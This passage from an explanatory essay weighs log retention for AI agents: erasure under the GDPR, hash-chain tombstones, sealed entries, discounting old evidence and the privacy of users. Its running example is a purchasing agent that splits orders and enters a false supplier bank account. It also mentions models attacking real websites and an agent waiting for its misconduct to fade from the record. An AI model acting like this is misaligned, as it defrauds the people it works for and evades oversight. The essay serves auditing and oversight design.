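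For a high-risk system, the two laws fit together fairly well during the first six months, because the duty to keep logs gives the company a reason to store them. Articles 19 and 26 also allow data-protection law to change the period. After six months, the company needs a reason of its own. Investigating a suspected fraud is a good reason to keep the entries about Norvik, but not every email the agent ever read.

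### Erasing an entry without breaking the chain

A company may use a hash chain so that any deletion shows, but still have to delete an entry when someone exercises the right to erasure. In Sharif's draft, the company destroys the entry's content and leaves a tombstone, a marker that records the entry's original time and position, the date of the deletion and the reason for it. The tombstone also keeps the destroyed entry's hash, so a checker can confirm that it matches the hash in the next entry and accept the gap.

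This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the company's honesty. The checker can confirm that some entry with that hash once existed, but not that the tombstone's description of it is accurate or that anyone asked for its erasure. An employee who wanted to hide the changed account number could replace entry 7 with a tombstone and cite the GDPR. An auditor should count the tombstones and ask to see the erasure request for each one.

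Bindschaedler and colleagues store the content outside the chain in encrypted form. The chain holds only hashes and basic facts such as the time and the name of the tool, so destroying the key makes the content unreadable and leaves the chain intact. But a program calculates the key for each entry from a key for its whole batch, so the company can recalculate an entry's key after destroying it. To erase one entry, the company has to destroy the batch key, which would also make the other 99 entries unreadable unless it first gives them new protection. The batch key in turn comes from a single master secret, so the same problem seems to arise one level up. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR.

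Even a hash can reveal something about a person, because anyone can hash guesses and compare the results. If an investigator knows everything in an entry except a ten-digit account number, an ordinary computer can try all ten billion possibilities in under an hour. Sharif's draft tells companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form", yet it also recommends keeping a hash of the erased content in the tombstone. That hash is harmless if the content was a long email, but it may defeat the erasure if the content was a short entry with one unknown detail.

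### What a longer record finds

The best reason to keep old entries is that some patterns emerge slowly. Suppose the purchasing agent's ten split requests, with their combined likelihood ratio of 1,024, are spread over a year. If the company deletes entries after six months, a reviewer will see about five splits at any time, with a combined ratio of 32. The evidence will never get much stronger than that, however long the agent keeps splitting requests.

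Other facts are discovered late. A supplier may complain a year after a missing payment, or an accountant may find the false bank details when preparing the annual accounts. Often nobody knew what to look for when the entry was new. Anthropic discovered its models' attacks on real websites by searching old runs, which it could do only because it had kept them.

Keeping only recent jobs on the record also helps a dishonest agent whose bad results could pass for bad luck. Suppose an honest agent's work turns out badly 5% of the time, and a dishonest one's 20% of the time because its operator cuts corners. Customers start out 99% sure that the dishonest agent is honest. One bad job lowers their confidence only to 96%, because honest agents also have bad luck. After a hundred jobs with 20 bad results, the evidence favors dishonesty by more than a million to one. But if the record shows only the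 last ten jobs, two of them bad, the evidence favors dishonesty by only about four to one, and customers will still be 96% sure that the agent is honest.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that any long-lived player whose conduct others observe only imperfectly can't forever keep up a false reputation for behaviour that isn't in its interest. Once everyone believes in the reputation, an occasional lapse barely damages it, so the player lapses. Over a long enough time, others can tell from the accumulated results that the reputation is false.

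The theorem supports using long records to find out what an agent is like. It gives less support to reputation as a motive for good behaviour, because once observers have learned the truth, the player has no false reputation left to protect. The theorem also concerns the very long run, and doesn't guarantee that observers will learn the truth within even ten years. And it assumes that the player stays the same throughout, whereas the company may replace the agent's model long before anyone has learned what the old one was like.

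### Old evidence and second chances

An agent's configuration changes so often that old entries in its record become less useful for prediction much faster than old facts about a person do. How much less useful has to be measured, and for people the answer may differ from what readers expect.

American law requires credit agencies to remove a personal bankruptcy from someone's file after ten years. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, David Musto (2004) found that when the bankruptcy disappeared, people's credit scores jumped, and banks gave them more credit cards with higher total limits. The jump was largest for those who otherwise looked most creditworthy. Later their scores fell, and they failed to pay more often than their scores before the removal had predicted.

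The ten-year-old fact was still informative, and lenders who lost it made worse decisions. Some of the borrowers were probably worse off too, since they took on debts they couldn't repay. This is evidence that deleting old information can do harm.

The study doesn't show that bankruptcies should stay on file for life, though. Its subjects were the same people after ten years, and a law that gives people a fresh start may be worth some bad loans. People also have less reason to try again if they know a mistake will stay on their record forever. For a software agent, this argument applies mostly to the people around it. An operator who has fixed a fault needs a way to regain customers. Otherwise he will be tempted to abandon the agent's name and start again under another, and customers will lose the whole record.

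Errors are a stronger reason for limits. The reviewer who flagged the ten split requests may have overlooked an instruction that explained them. If the flag stays on file for years, it becomes less relevant and also harder to correct, because the people who remember the instruction may have left. Recording the explanation beside the flag helps only if somebody found the explanation at the time.

### The people in the log

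An agent's log is also a record of the people it works for. An assistant that runs a woman's errands might book a taxi to a clinic, order vitamins, move a meeting and ask about a larger flat. Each entry is unremarkable on its own, but someone who reads all four may guess that she is pregnant before she has told her family.

American judges call this effect the mosaic theory, because small tiles that mean nothing alone can together form a picture. A federal appeals court relied on this reasoning in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). The police suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of dealing in cocaine. They attached a GPS device to his car without a valid warrant and tracked it for 28 days. The government argued that this was not a search, because anyone may watch a car on a public road. The court disagreed and overturned his conviction. It reasoned that passers-by may see single trips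 but nobody sees all of them, and that a month of trips reveals far more than the individual trips do, because it shows what someone does repeatedly and what he never does. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012, but on the narrower ground that the police had physically attached the device to the car.

The mosaic theory rests on the same reasoning as the case for judging an agent's actions together. If ten entries can reveal something about the agent that no single entry does, they can also reveal something about its user. A company can't store the entries as evidence about the agent without also creating a risk to the user's privacy.

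In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued that courts should reject the theory. Courts traditionally decide whether each step of an investigation, taken separately, was a search. Under the mosaic theory, they have to decide how many steps to group together, and Kerr thought that judges would struggle to do so consistently. If 28 days of tracking is a search, a court would still have to decide whether a week is, and whether to add the GPS data to phone records or to what another police force collected. Officers need to know the answers before they start, but they can't if an investigation becomes unlawful at a point that nobody has defined.

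Those objections are strong against a rule that a judge applies afterwards, but they matter much less to a company choosing how long to keep its logs, because it can pick a number of days and announce it in advance. The number will be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. Kerr's question about grouping still needs an answer, because deleting the record of the woman's errands after 30 days protects her very little if a separate log of her payments lasts for five years.

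The purchasing agent's log is less intimate, but it still contains some personal detail. A request for a special chair may reveal an employee's back injury. The employee didn't choose to use an agent and may not know that the log exists.

### Deleting, sealing and discounting

A company that doesn't want to keep everything in full view has three main options. It can delete old entries, seal them (encrypt them and let someone open them only for a stated reason), or keep them readable but give them less weight as they age. The table compares the options for the purchasing agent, assuming the company deletes or seals entries after six months, or halves their weight every year.

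| | Keep everything | Delete | Seal | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ratio of ten splits over a year | 1,024 | About 32 | About 32 until someone opens the seal | About 150 |
| Fraud that surfaces after two years | Entries available | Entries gone | Entries available with permission | Entries available |
| A mistaken flag after two years | Counts in full | Gone | Out of sight | Counts for a quarter |
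| Private details of staff | Exposed indefinitely | Exposed for six months | Exposed if someone opens the seal | Exposed indefinitely |

The reviewer keeps a running sum of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and applies the discount to those logarithms. If the weight halves every year, a flag with a ratio of 100 counts as a ratio of 10 after one year and about 3 after two. Reassuring evidence fades too, so an agent with a good record that then does nothing for years drifts back towards the base rate.

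Different entries should lose weight at different rates. A habit such as splitting orders should count for much less once the model changes. But if the false account number is still in the supplier register after two years, it is as dangerous as on the day the agent entered it. The company should therefore discount older evidence of the agent's habits, but give full weight to any action whose effects nobody has undone. An agent could also wait for its past misconduct to lose weight, which is another reason not to discount a grave act merely because it is old.

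Discounting doesn't protect the people who appear in the log, because every entry remains readable. Sealing protects them better. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues designed, the company can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand, and those keys won't open the others. Norvik's auditor could read the change of account number without seeing anyone's request for a chair. The protection fails if a court orders the company to hand over the key to the whole batch. The company would also do better to have somebody else hold the keys, since a seal gives little protection if the company's own managers can open it whenever they like. Sealed personal data are still personal data under the GDPR, so sealing can't justify keeping them indefinitely.

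The main reason to keep old log entries is to detect slow patterns, which nobody can do while the entries are sealed. The company can avoid much of this problem by extracting a few facts before it seals the entries. For each large request, it could keep an unsealed record of the date, the amount, the configuration and whether the agent split the order, without the emails or names. A reviewer could then count ten splits over a year and use that count as her reason for opening the seal.

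Deletion gives the strongest protection and can't be reversed, so its timing should depend on how long each kind of harm takes to surface. Supplier account and payment details should be kept at least until the annual accounts are finished and the time for disputes has passed. The text of a colleague's email about her back can be deleted much sooner, once the chair has arrived and nobody has a complaint. Because a company could use a deletion schedule to get rid of evidence without breaking the chain, it should suspend deletion of the relevant entries when an agent is under investigation, and an outsider should be able to see that it did.
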